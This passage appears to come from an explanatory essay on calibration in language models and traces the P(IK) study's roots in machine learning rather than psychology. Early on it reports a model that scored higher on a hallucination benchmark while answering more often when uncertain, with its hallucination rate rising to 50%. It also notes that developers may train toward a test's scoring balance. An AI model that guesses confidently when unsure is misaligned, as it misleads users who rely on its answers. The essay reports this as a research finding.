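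Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest when the test launched, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions, a tenth of the total, to help developers make their models more reliable. But a separate test does not change the established ones that Kalai and colleagues most wanted to revise.

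A model can improve on such a score while guessing more. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8 but also answered more often when uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

To see how both can happen, suppose Opus 4.8 got 50 of 100 questions right and Opus 5 got 57. The table applies the reported hallucination rates to the questions each model didn't get right.

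| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, 1 point off | Score, 3 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50 | 18 | 32 | 32 | −4 |
| Opus 5 | 57 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 35.5 | −7.5 |

The newer model is better with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer but worse with a penalty of three. If developers do train for this test, they will train for its balance between errors and missed answers, which may not suit a doctor or a lawyer. The results also show that a company can aim for calibration, measure honesty in every system card and still release a model that declines to answer less often than the one before it.

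### Where the 2022 study got its ideas

This research may not have come from psychology, whatever influence it had on training. Kadavath and colleagues cite 34 works, but no studies of human memory and nothing by Hart, Koriat or Nelson. The only title they cite that mentions metacognition is *Linguistic calibration through metacognition*, the BlenderBot paper, which they describe as perhaps the most similar work to theirs. That was the paper's earlier title, and Mielke and colleagues dropped "metacognition" from the final one.

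A source can influence a paper that doesn't cite it. The Anthropic researchers, for example, use the Brier score throughout without citing Brier. But anyone can recognise that score from its formula, and P(IK) contains nothing as specific to Hart's procedure.

P(IK) also has a likely source in machine learning. Kadavath and colleagues call the component they added to the model a "value head", a term from reinforcement learning. A value head predicts the average reward a system will receive from its current position. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, that average is the chance of answering correctly, which is P(IK). Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning to train assistants, so its researchers could have thought of P(IK) without an account of human memory.

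The researchers did the study because of their interest in AI safety. They wanted models to be honest, which included being truthful, being calibrated and accurately predicting their own behaviour. They were particularly interested in whether honesty learned on easy questions would carry over to hard ones, because a future model might know things that people don't and can't check. The works they cite include proposals for truthful AI and for finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. They also cite research on letting a model decline to answer, which machine learning calls "selective prediction".

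The connection with Lin and colleagues' work on GPT-3 and arithmetic was more direct. The two teams used the same calibration measure under different names, and two of Lin's co-authors, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, commented on a draft of the Anthropic study. Ideas evidently moved between researchers who knew one another and shared an interest in honest AI, and not all of that exchange can be traced through citations.

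Mielke and colleagues are therefore the main link between psychology's vocabulary and both the Anthropic study and Llama 3. The link is weak because they called their question metacognition but answered it entirely with machine-learning techniques, which can be used without knowing anything about how people judge their own memories.

### Calibration before language models

The measures have a longer history in forecasting and statistics. In 1950, 15 years before Hart's experiments, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score for checking weather forecasts expressed as probabilities. He added up the squared errors for every possible outcome. If a forecaster gave rain a 70% chance and it rained, the score was (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Researchers who study right and wrong answers usually count only one term, which gives 0.09.

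The score can be calculated without knowing how the forecaster arrived at the number. A weather bureau can use it to check a person, a formula or a computer program in the same way. This made it easy to apply to neural networks and later to language models.

Machine-learning researchers had worked on calibration for years before *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought it wide attention. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks, such as those that classify images, were often more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. As a simple correction, they recommended choosing one temperature that makes the network's probabilities match its accuracy on a separate set of examples, then using it for everything else. The Anthropic researchers used the same kind of correction on their assistant models.

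Kadavath and colleagues cite Guo's paper for basic facts about calibration and as a comparison for their charts. Their choice of measure also followed machine-learning custom. They sorted predictions into ten groups and calculated the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They also calculated a version that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. With two equal-sized groups and gaps of 0.05 and 0.15, the first gives 0.10 and the second about 0.11, because squaring gives more weight to the larger gap. Kadavath and colleagues thought the second was better founded in theory, but relied mainly on the first because other papers did.

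Psychologists contributed to the general statistical methods for scoring confidence. From the 1970s, psychologists who studied judgment drew the same kind of calibration charts for people's confidence, and the AUROC comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists helped develop alongside radar engineers. But researchers can use these methods without adopting any view about the feeling of knowing.

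Anthropic's researchers could have trained P(IK), Meta could have trained Llama 3 to refuse, and Damani and colleagues could have rewarded accurate confidence without Hart's and Koriat's research. But without proper scoring rules, Damani and colleagues' reward would have no Brier penalty, and the first stage of training and the P(IK) head would need a different measure of error.

Psychology's influence is easier to find in later research. Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea of asking for several guesses, but used it in a prompt, not in training. In studies that did train models, Fu and colleagues drew on Hart and Koriat, and Park and colleagues drew on signal detection theory.

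Fu's and Park's teams published their papers in 2026, too late to have influenced GPT-4 or Llama 3, and both experimented on open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In the closest collaboration between a developer and a metacognition researcher, Google DeepMind and Stephen Fleming studied how models respond to advice. They tested finished models and did not propose a way to train them.
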